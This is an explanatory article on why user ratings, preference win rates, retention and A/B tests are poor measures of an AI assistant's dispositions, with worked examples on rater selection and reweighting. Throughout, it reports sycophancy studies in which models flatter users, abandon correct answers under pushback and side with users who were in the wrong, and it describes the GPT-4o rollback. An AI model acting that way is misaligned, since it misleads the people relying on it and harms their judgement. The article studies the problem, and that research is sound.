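# User ratings, thumbs signals and A/B test outcomes as measures of model dispositions

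## What the signals record and what a disposition is

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT record whether users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which of two answers they pick, whether they continue the conversation, and whether they come back the next day. Product teams add up these reactions, often in a randomised experiment (an A/B test), to decide whether a new version of a model should replace the old one. Some also use the reactions in training. The totals describe people's reactions, while honesty and flattery are ways the model tends to behave, including towards people who never clicked on anything. Concluding that a new version is more honest or flatters less because users liked it more therefore needs an argument.

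### Dispositions

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations, including ones that the users in a given sample did not bring up. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate users where an independent judgement would not. Another is overconfidence, the tendency to express more certainty than the model's accuracy warrants.

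Philosophers usually illustrate dispositions with a glass, which is fragile even if it never leaves the shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the common analysis, which pairs a stimulus condition (someone strikes the glass) with a manifestation (it breaks). Two objects can differ in their dispositions even if they have behaved identically so far. Philosophers disagree about a fragile glass in a padded box, which won't break when someone strikes it. Some hold that the glass is still disposed to break and the padding masks this, while others hold that it is disposed to break only when struck without the padding. A similar problem arises in measuring an AI assistant, because the company gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and the model may behave differently without it. The stated range of conditions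 therefore has to specify the system prompt.

In symbols, let $q(x)$ be the weight that the stated range gives to situation $x$, and let $P_m(b \mid x)$ be the probability that model $m$ shows behaviour $b$ in that situation. The strength of the disposition is

$$D(m) = \sum_x q(x)\,P_m(b \mid x).$$

A single response is one draw from one of these probabilities. A model that gives way to mistaken objections one time in ten will hold firm in most screenshots, so one screenshot reveals very little about its disposition. Many responses to one kind of question don't reveal much more. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a measured disposition describes a model only so far as it recurs across test items, framings and tasks. Zare (2026) reaches a similar standard through philosophy in *Functional Emotion Without Character*.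 Different internal organisations can produce the same output, so a record of approved outputs is weak evidence, and one has to check that the tendency survives perturbation, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives. Asking the model about itself doesn't replace these checks, because the dispositions it claims in a questionnaire may not carry over to what it does, as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) points out.

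Capability is a different kind of quantity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat the chance of success on a task as rising steadily with capability, whereas for a tendency both too little and too much can lead to failure. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. The middle option has the highest expected value (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless chooser goes for the 500 and an overcautious one takes the 10. They write the probability of success as a product of two S-shaped curves,

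$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the band that the task tolerates, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Agreement with users plausibly works like this, since a model that never yields will contradict people who are right.

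Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to summarizing a tendency as a single rate, because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. If a model gives way in 5% of factual disputes and 40% of disputes over personal decisions, the same model has an overall rate of 12% on a test set with 80% factual disputes and 22.5% on an even split. In product data, users' requests determine the mix, so no evaluator has chosen it.

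User satisfaction is a reader's reaction to an answer. The same answer may please one reader and annoy another, and a reader may be fully satisfied with a false answer.

### The signals

A thumbs rating is a voluntary click of approval or disapproval on one response. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, of which 32 asked users for feedback. Typically the user sees two thumb icons near the output, and a click often opens a panel with preset reasons and a box for free text. The presets always covered topics such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. The log then holds the vote and any reasons the user added. When the researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the text on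 the screen or to the whole feature. Some participants who had a more serious problem to report, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it.

Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. When ratings are this rare, it matters whether thumbs-up are divided by all ratings or by all responses. Suppose one version collects 6 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down per 1,000 responses and its successor collects 9 of each. The thumbs-up share of ratings falls from 60% to 50%, while thumbs-up per response rise by half, and both are reasonable metrics to track.

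In a side-by-side choice, a user or annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The log records each pick, and averaging the picks gives a win rate, where 50% means no preference either way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such comparisons to refine the models behind its role-play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked the responses by how engaging they were. When comparing an old version with a new one, the researchers continued the conversation with one of the two responses at random, regardless of which the annotator preferred, so that the history would not favour either model. Versions from before the public launch beat their predecessors in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. These win rates measure only which responses annotators found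 more engaging, not why they found them so.

Implicit signals are things users do without being asked for an opinion, which analysts identify from the messages and times in the log. Meta, for instance, counted a user as continuing if they sent another message within 10 minutes. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, users repeated a question 10,337 times, rephrased one 4,773 times, and explicitly disliked a response 65 times. It also flags skimming, where the next message arrived within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the answer. An analyst can report any of these events as a share of responses.

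User actions are abundant, but someone has to decide what each one meant. A user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or complaining about it, as Hong and colleagues note. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) suggests that negative follow-up messages may result from badly written prompts or refusals as well as from unsatisfying answers. Refusals make dispositions harder to measure, because a user may complain about a refusal that was right.

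Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated period, such as a day or a week. If 1,000 people use an assistant on Monday and 400 of them return on Tuesday, next-day retention is 40%. Meta used a close relative, engagement breadth. For each user $i$ and each period $d$ in a window $\mathcal{D}$, the log holds a 1 if the user engaged and a 0 otherwise; the researchers average over periods for each user and then over the $n$ users in a group:

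$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d}.$$

When return visits are counted by day, a user who visits on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. Unlike a thumbs rating, this number isn't tied to a particular response, so no one can tell which answer led the user to return.

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the averages of chosen metrics. Each user gets one version. The groups are the arms of the test, and the log adds the arm to everything else it holds about the user. The usual result is a lift, the percentage by which a metric in the test arm exceeds the same metric in the control arm:

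$$\text{lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{test mean}}{\text{control mean}} - 1\right).$$

A breadth of 0.21 against 0.20 is thus a lift of 5%. Meta typically gave each arm 10% of traffic and measured the results over one week; its best versions gained 8.8% in breadth. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and evaluates them using thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An A/B test is therefore a way of comparing the other signals between versions. Random assignment gives good grounds for attributing a difference in thumbs to the new version, but it doesn't change what thumbs measure.

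### Five links from disposition to dashboard

Between a model's disposition and a lift on a dashboard there is a chain of five links, each with its own way of failing.

1. The disposition itself, over a stated range of situations. If nobody has stated the range, two people may take the same figure as evidence about different tendencies.
2. The behaviour that the disposition produces on the prompts users happen to send. A tendency that appears only under unusual prompts leaves no trace when none arrive.
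3. What the user notices. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer often cannot tell a confident error from a confident truth.
4. Whether the user reacts. The people who click, and the moments at which they click, may be unrepresentative.
5. How the company averages and compares the reactions. A mean over all conversations can hide a large change in a few of them, or cancel a gain in one quality against a loss in another.

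Putting the links into a formula makes it easier to see where the two quantities part. Let $u(x)$ be the share of user traffic that prompt $x$ makes up, and let $r(x,y)$ be the average recorded reaction to answer $y$, with zero for users who do nothing. The signal is then

$$S(m) = \sum_x u(x) \sum_y P_m(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The disposition $D(m)$ depends on the weights $q$ and the behaviour $b$, and neither appears in this expression. $S$ tracks $D$ only if user traffic resembles the range of situations of interest and users' reactions vary more with the behaviour in question than with everything else in the answer.

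### When a proxy is valid

A proxy is something one measures in place of the thing one wants to know. It is valid if it changes when the trait changes and doesn't change when only other things do. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that the attribute must exist and that variation in it must cause the variation in the measurements. A correlation across releases is not enough to show this. If each new version happened to be both faster and less sycophantic, retention might rise because of the speed alone.

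Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turned the two halves of the requirement into a test for language models that judge text. They edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed wording, length or formatting but left the relation between claim and evidence alone, while others made the claim overreach. A good judge keeps its verdict after the first kind of edit and changes it after the second. The seven judges scored 94.5% on stability but changed their verdict in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither figure constrains the other, just as a thermometer's steady reading doesn't show that it responds to temperature.

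The test carries over to user ratings by analogy, with two complications. First, whether an edit counts as harmless depends on what is being measured. A warmer tone should change a measure of tone but not a measure of sycophancy, so thumbs ratings may be a fair proxy for how much people enjoy an assistant but a poor one for its judgement. Second, if users reward flattery, thumbs ratings will rise with sycophancy, and a team that treats every rise in ratings as an improvement will mistake the added sycophancy for progress.

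*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two ways a measure can fall short. It may vary with irrelevant features such as fluency or verbosity, or it may cover only part of what it is supposed to measure.

Suppose that versions A and B both give way to mistaken objections 10% of the time, but B has a warmer manner. Per 1,000 responses, A gets 6 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, and B gets 8 and 2. Approval rises from 60% to 80%, a lift of 33%, although the disposition to give way has not changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this construct-irrelevant variance.

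Suppose that versions C and D answer identically except when a user announces a plan to stop a prescribed medicine without telling the doctor. C then objects 95% of the time and D 40%. If one conversation in a million contains this request and each arm of the test sees 200,000 conversations, the expected number per arm is 0.2, and an arm has about an 82% chance of seeing none. Even if the request comes up, a user who rates 0.6% of turns will probably not rate that one. C and D will probably get about the same scores, but after a release to 20 million conversations a week, about 20 people a week will make the request. The test lacks what *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls content validity, which means that the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured.

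### How preferences become a training target

In post-training, developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses from people or existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers by a weighted set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated answers more likely.

Human preferences usually enter through a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Nie and colleagues give the standard recipe. Annotators choose between two responses to a context $x$, and the reward model $r$ learns to score the chosen response $y_c$ above the rejected one $y_r$ by minimising

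$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A reward model's loss on a pair of responses is 0.69 when it scores them equally and 0.13 when it scores the chosen response 2 points higher. The formula doesn't include the reason for the choice. If annotators tend to prefer warm responses, the model can lower its loss by scoring warmth, just as it can by recognising correct answers.

Clicks can be used in the same way. Meta trained other models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used their scores to help select which of several candidate answers to train on. OpenAI added thumbs data to the reward itself in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it began to withdraw within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. After such training, the thumbs-up rate should rise in the next A/B test whether the answers improved or the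 model only got better at drawing clicks.

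## Who rates, and at which moments

A thumbs-up rate is calculated only from the responses that users rate, and most responses never get a rating. Whether it also describes unrated responses depends on who rates and what prompts them to.

### How many responses get a rating

Users rate between about 0.1% and 7% of responses, according to published figures. The high figures come from a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that visitors gave the larger of its two models a thumbs-up on 4.0% of turns and a thumbs-down on 3.0%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022, in which users rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. Only 31% of users rated any messages.

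The figures for two later products are lower. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that the 0.6% of turns that developers rated in Cider Chat were spread over about 2% of conversations. On Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, users can press and hold a message and pick a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, but the range comes from an earlier filing by Morandi and Viswanathan.

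A low rating rate can still give an accurate average if the rated responses are a random sample. If a company picked 1% of a million responses at random and learned whether each user was satisfied, the average of those 10,000 ratings would usually fall within a percentage point of the true figure. But users choose whether to rate, and that choice depends on what their rating would be. Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random.

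There is little direct evidence on how raters differ from other users, and the best of it concerns the kind of task. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so people who want a spreadsheet formula are probably underrepresented. There is also some evidence on loyalty. In a regression that controlled for how many prompts people sent on their first day, users who gave hearts or thumbs-up were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later, and users who gave thumbs-down were less likely. People who gave up on the product without rating anything don't appear in its ratings, so a company that relies on ratings will give too much weight to those who stayed.

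Strength of feeling probably matters too. Morandi and Viswanathan hold that the people who click are mostly very pleased or very annoyed. They cite a deployment in which 34% of ratings were positive while true satisfaction was estimated at 83%, though the gap is only as reliable as the correction used to produce that estimate. Users' messages also lean negative. In the Cider Chat logs, a language model classified about 7% of turns as negative in tone and 1% as positive. *Reading Between the Lines* suggests this is because developers who get a poor answer have to write again to get a better one, while those who get a good answer often have no reason to. Classifying tone therefore has its own selection problem, even though it covers far more turns than thumbs do (8% against 0.6%). It also misses the third of conversations that consisted of a single user message.

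The evidence on differences between countries is indirect. It shows that people in different places prefer different models, but not that they click at different rates. The best guide to differences in click rates is research on surveys and recommender systems, where volunteers also supply the ratings. Researchers in both fields have developed corrections because they could not treat volunteers as a random sample.

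### What the positive share leaves out

Let $S$ now stand for the share of responses that satisfied the user and $D = 1 - S$ for the share that did not. Let $a$ be the chance that a satisfied user rates the response and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Suppose also that satisfied raters always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied raters always click thumbs-down. Out of $N$ responses the company then collects $N S a$ thumbs-up and $N D b$ thumbs-down, and the share of ratings that are positive is

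$$\text{observed positive share} = \frac{S a}{S a + D b}.$$

The observed share equals $S$ only when $a = b$, or when everyone or no one is satisfied. Here is an invented comparison between a candid and a flattering variant of an assistant.

| Per 100,000 responses | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 76,000 |
| Chance that a satisfied user rates ($a$) | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that a dissatisfied user rates ($b$) | 2% | 2% |
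| Thumbs-up | 800 | 1,520 |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 480 |
| Observed positive share | 67% | 76% |

The flattering variant wins by nine points even though fewer of its users are satisfied. The only difference in clicking behaviour is that its satisfied users are twice as likely to rate. That is at least plausible, because people may want to return a compliment but have little reason to rate a plain correct answer once they have it.

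Dividing thumbs-up by thumbs-down makes the mechanism easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{S}{D} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

The ratio of positive to negative ratings is the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users multiplied by the ratio of their clicking rates. This gives 4 × ½ = 2 for the candid variant and about 3.2 × 1 = 3.2 for the flattering one. At these clicking rates, the flattering variant would tie with the candid one even if it satisfied only two thirds of its users.

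Collecting more ratings doesn't help. The nine-point gap is already more than five standard errors wide, so the wrong variant wins with statistical significance, and ten times the traffic would only make the result more significant. Dividing by all responses instead of all ratings doesn't help either, because the flattering variant also gets more thumbs-up per response (1.52% against 0.80%). Thumbs-down per response does rank the two correctly here, at 0.48% for the flattering variant and 0.40% for the other, but only because dissatisfied users of both variants are equally likely to click. If flattery made some of them less likely to click, lowering $b$ to 1.5% for that variant, it would collect 360 thumbs-down and win on that measure too.

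The company has two counts, which are not enough to determine three unknowns (the satisfaction rate, $a$ and $b$). The candid variant's 800 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down are consistent with 80% satisfaction if $a$ = 1% and $b$ = 2%, with 50% if $a$ = 1.6% and $b$ = 0.8%, and with 90% if $a$ = 0.9% and $b$ = 4%.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined Claude.ai conversations that could disempower users in ways they would later regret. Thumbs-up rates were above the baseline in conversations where this potential was moderate or severe. More of these users may have been satisfied, or the satisfied ones may have been more willing to click, and the ratings alone don't show which.

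Users also probably don't always click the right button. When crowdworkers judged responses that BlenderBot 3's users had rated, they agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes.

### Moments that attract a click

The chance of a click also changes within a conversation. Nie and colleagues found four biases in the thumbs data from Meta's role-play characters, and these biases affected the models they trained to predict clicks.

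Users often skip the thumbs on an early clarifying question and rate the concrete answer that comes later, so a model trained on those clicks favours long answers over questions. The skipped ratings also lower the thumbs-up rate of a model that asks questions. Suppose two versions of a model each get 20 thumbs-up in 1,000 conversations. The version that answers at once sends 1,000 responses and has a rate of 2%. The version that asks one clarifying question first sends 2,000 responses and has a rate of 1%, although its users are just as happy. The metric therefore penalises asking first, which is often the better habit, particularly when a request is ambiguous.

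Ratings also cluster at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night and flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues saw the same clustering in a different Meta product, where users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly. The log then attaches the rating to the farewell, even if the useful answer came several messages earlier.

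The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies with what people are doing, such as romantic role-play or image generation. If role-play draws nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and image requests draw equal numbers of each, a version that attracts more role-play will show a higher positive share even if its answers are no better. A model trained on these ratings can exploit the difference by recognising the activity instead of assessing the answer's quality.

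Nie and colleagues found that their models' predictions relied too heavily on how happy the user had seemed before the last response and too little on the response itself, so a mediocre reply in a cheerful conversation got a high score.

They give no rates for any of these biases, and people use role-play characters differently from an assistant at work, so the sizes may not carry over. Han and colleagues describe a related problem that matters for any assistant. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a correct one, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally.

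Meta decided not to use predicted clicks as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of the four biases and the failure of one over-optimised version.

### One opinion per pair

Paid annotators who have to choose between two responses don't decide whether to click, but it's still unclear how much one person's choice reveals. Nie and colleagues tested this with pairs of responses from user traffic, each judged by three annotators. They built one evaluation set from the pairs on which all three agreed, and another in which each pair had the label of one randomly picked annotator. They then compared reward models trained on these annotations with an untrained baseline.

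On the single-label set, the baseline predicted 59.0% of choices and the trained models that scored one response at a time predicted 58.9% to 60.2%, so training appeared to make almost no difference. On the unanimous set, the baseline predicted 66.8% and the same trained models about 71%. The models that took both responses as input together improved on the baseline by five to six points on the unanimous set and by about two on the single-label set.

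This kind of noise shrinks real differences. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, measured accuracy becomes $0.2 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the accuracy on clean labels, and a real gain of 4 points shows up as 2.4. Noisy labels did less harm in training, where models that learned from single or conflicting labels did about as well on the unanimous set as models that learned from unanimous ones. This is presumably because the errors average out over many pairs. Nie and colleagues add that tasks that require factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

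In product data, each vote usually comes from one user about one exchange that no other user saw, so a team that compares two versions using these votes may miss a real difference between them.

Keeping only unanimous pairs also has a drawback. Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless and sometimes because they want different things, and this rule drops both kinds of pair. That may be tolerable for measuring engagement, but reasonable people differ on how blunt or deferential a model should be, so for those traits the dropped pairs may be the informative ones.

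### Whose preferences the ratings represent

Paid annotators follow a company's guidelines. At Meta, they often judged conversations that other people had started. Their rankings reflect the company's idea of a good response as the annotators understood it, which Han and colleagues argue may differ from what everyday users care about.

Volunteer voters bring their own questions and judge by their own standards. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, visitors to a public website compare answers from two models and vote. These visitors are people who enjoy comparing language models or need to. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets of this type as drawing on narrow communities and leaning towards coding and similar tasks.

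People who opt in to testing are another distinct group. The BlenderBot figures above cover only users who agreed to share their data, and the researchers classed 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations as adversarial. Users liked 1.5% of the chatbot's messages in adversarial conversations and 2.6% in the others. If the share of adversarial conversations changed, the chatbot's approval rate would change even if the model stayed the same.

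Kirk and colleagues recorded who their raters were, which is necessary for finding out how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and asked about their background and what they wanted from a language model. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They opened each conversation with a prompt of their own, rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they rated highest. Instructions kept responses to about 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings.

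The participants rated responses as part of a paid task, so satisfied and dissatisfied people were about equally likely to give a rating, and the gap between $a$ and $b$ largely disappears. Selection happens earlier, when people sign up for paid online work in English. Kirk and colleagues built two samples of 300, from the UK and the US, to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but even these deviated somewhat. The dataset as a whole skews White, Western and educated.

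The models date from 2023, so their ranking is of less interest now than how it varied with the raters. Among US participants, PaLM 2 ranked four places below its overall position. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. The subject also mattered. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Random groups of 100 participants differed so much that the scores of the top ten models were spread fairly evenly. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than they had among their own participants. They suggest that different topics, more varied raters or different incentives could explain this, but can't say which is responsible.

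They also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 White Americans chose models that the US sample as a whole rated at least as highly as the choices of representative panels, but non-White participants were worse off with those models. A company that looked only at the average would have seen an improvement and missed this loss. Even the most popular model in the US sample had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models shown.

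Before the conversations, most participants agreed strongly that a model should be factual, but the values they stated correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a particular response. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversation, the model or the task design may explain part of this. Even so, it is risky to infer from people's ratings which traits they would endorse on reflection, or to infer their ratings from the traits they endorse.

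*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models to individual users, uses the 2024 data and notes that few datasets have the features such fine-tuning requires.

### What reweighting can repair

Survey researchers handle uneven response with post-stratification. They divide the population into groups, estimate the quantity within each, and average the estimates using the groups' true sizes. For ratings this gives

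$$\hat{Q} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \hat{q}_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is group $c$'s share of all responses and $\hat{q}_c$ is the positive share among the ratings in that group.

Suppose that half of an assistant's responses concern code and satisfy 60% of users, and the other half are friendly chat and satisfy 90%. People rate 1% of the code responses and 4% of the chat responses, and satisfaction doesn't affect whether they rate. The raw share of positive ratings is 84%, because four in five ratings come from chat. Weighting each half by its share of responses gives the correct figure, 75%. The same method works for countries, languages, or light and heavy users, as long as the company knows each group's share of traffic and every group has some ratings.

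Reweighting groups fails when satisfaction itself affects whether users within a group leave a rating. In the invented comparison above, satisfied users of the candid variant rate half as often as dissatisfied ones. If that holds in every country and for every task, each group's estimate is wrong in the same direction, and better weights don't correct the average.

Morandi and Viswanathan measured the failure in a simulation. They took 20,000 responses with quality scores from GPT-4 and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which 62.5% of the responses reached. They then grouped the prompts by topic and dropped the half that fitted no group. Finally, they hid the scores and generated ratings in which dissatisfied users clicked more often than satisfied ones, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table gives the error of three estimates, in percentage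 points.

| Maximum ratio $b/a$ | Raw positive share | Reweighted by topic | Model with assumptions about $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Reweighting was nearly exact when only the topic affected the chance of a rating. But when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click, the raw share was 26% and reweighting raised it only to 38%.

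The last column comes from a statistical model that starts by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of responses and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as many, with some room around both figures. The model worked much better, except where dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than satisfied users. In that case it did worse than the raw share. But the simulation drew the satisfied users' rate from a range of 2% to 12%, centred on the assumed 7%, so the assumption was already a good one.

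Morandi and Viswanathan say that any operator can get the necessary facts from the feedback channel. That seems wrong. The channel gives thumbs-up per response, which is $S a$, and the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which is $D b / S a$. Calculating $a$ and $b$ from these requires knowing $S$, the quantity in question. The candid variant's dashboard shows two thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so an operator could easily conclude that satisfied users are more likely to rate, when in the example they are half as likely to click as dissatisfied users.

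Even with suitable assumptions, the estimate was imprecise. The model's 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 simulated runs, but it was typically 40 points wide, and the candid and flattering variants differ by four points. A company could reduce the uncertainty by surveying a random sample of users and persuading nearly all of them to answer, but the result would still count users who were satisfied because of the flattery.

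## Agreement and flattery in what users approve

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They concluded that people's preference for sycophantic answers was probably part of the cause (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It is hard to tell from ordinary preference data how large a part it plays, because an answer that agrees with the user may also be longer or warmer than its rival. Later experiments deliberately varied how readily assistants agreed with users and recorded how people rated the results.

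### One model with four system prompts

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing only its system prompt. The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona had to begin with agreement, raise concerns gently and treat any objection as a strong reason to move towards the user's view. The hard-sycophantic persona could never say that the user was wrong, and had to defer even when the user's claim conflicted with its own knowledge. The baseline had no persona instructions, so it shows the model's default behaviour.

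Naveed and Fain first tested the personas on published benchmarks. ELEPHANT contains requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, and a grader model judged whether each reply affirmed the user. MMLU-Pro consists of general-knowledge questions with no opinion from the user. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, the researchers repeatedly challenged the model's first answer in favour of a wrong or different one.

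They then recruited 200 people online, each of whom discussed three policy questions with one persona (stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics). Participants then rated on five-point scales how respectful the persona was, how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were. The last two columns of the table give each persona's average rating minus that of the objective persona, after statistical adjustment.

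| Persona | Replies that affirm the user (ELEPHANT) | Accuracy without pressure (MMLU-Pro) | Accuracy under pressure (TruthfulQA) | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

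The instructions barely affected the model's general knowledge but greatly affected whether it kept its answers. Within the first two turns of the TruthfulQA conversations, the hard-sycophantic persona changed its answer in 2,728 of 3,160 cases, compared with 923 for the objective persona.

Participants nevertheless liked the objective persona least. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26. Neither sycophantic persona got significantly higher ratings than the baseline, and both scored slightly lower on satisfaction. One likely reason is that the baseline was already very agreeable. On test questions with two possible answers, where 50% would be neutral, it sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. An average of 4.41 out of 5 also leaves little room for improvement. With about 50 people per persona, the study could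 have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

A company choosing between these personas on satisfaction alone would prefer the baseline to the objective persona, although the baseline's accuracy under pressure is 22 points lower. It would see no clear difference between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona, although their accuracy differs by 51 points.

The objective persona's instructions also told it to skip praise, keep its answers short and admit uncertainty, so participants may have objected to its manner rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts did not vary agreement separately from warmth and tone, and that they can't say which lowered the ratings. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Participants rated the personas on policy questions, which have no correct answers, so they never saw a persona abandon a fact,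 and the ratings don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

The personas did not differ detectably in how long people talked to them, with averages of 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges per discussion. This is weak evidence about voluntary engagement, because the instructions asked for at least four exchanges (a fault in the interface let some people stop earlier) and everyone received the same payment. About 37% of discussions ended with a changed opinion, again with no significant difference between personas. Participants lost confidence in their opinion more often after talking to the objective persona, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Losing confidence is a plausible reason for liking a conversation less, though whether it is good depends on whether the confidence was justified.

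A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic persona. A grader model that didn't know which persona had helped scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points overall, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. The emails were short and fairly easy, so they may have left little for blunter feedback to improve.

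### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied tone separately from agreement. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image even when no fact is in dispute. To see how common it is, they gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

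The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four dilemmas and read a single reply from an AI. The reply either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict, and its tone was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, 801 participants read the machine-like replies, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The affirming model affirmed them about as often as leading commercial assistants affirm their users.

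Participants who received affirmation felt more in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. In their messages to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. One possible reason is that affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

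Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called the affirming models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is a problem for a company that reads these ratings, because users who think they have received an impartial opinion have no reason to rate it lower for flattery.

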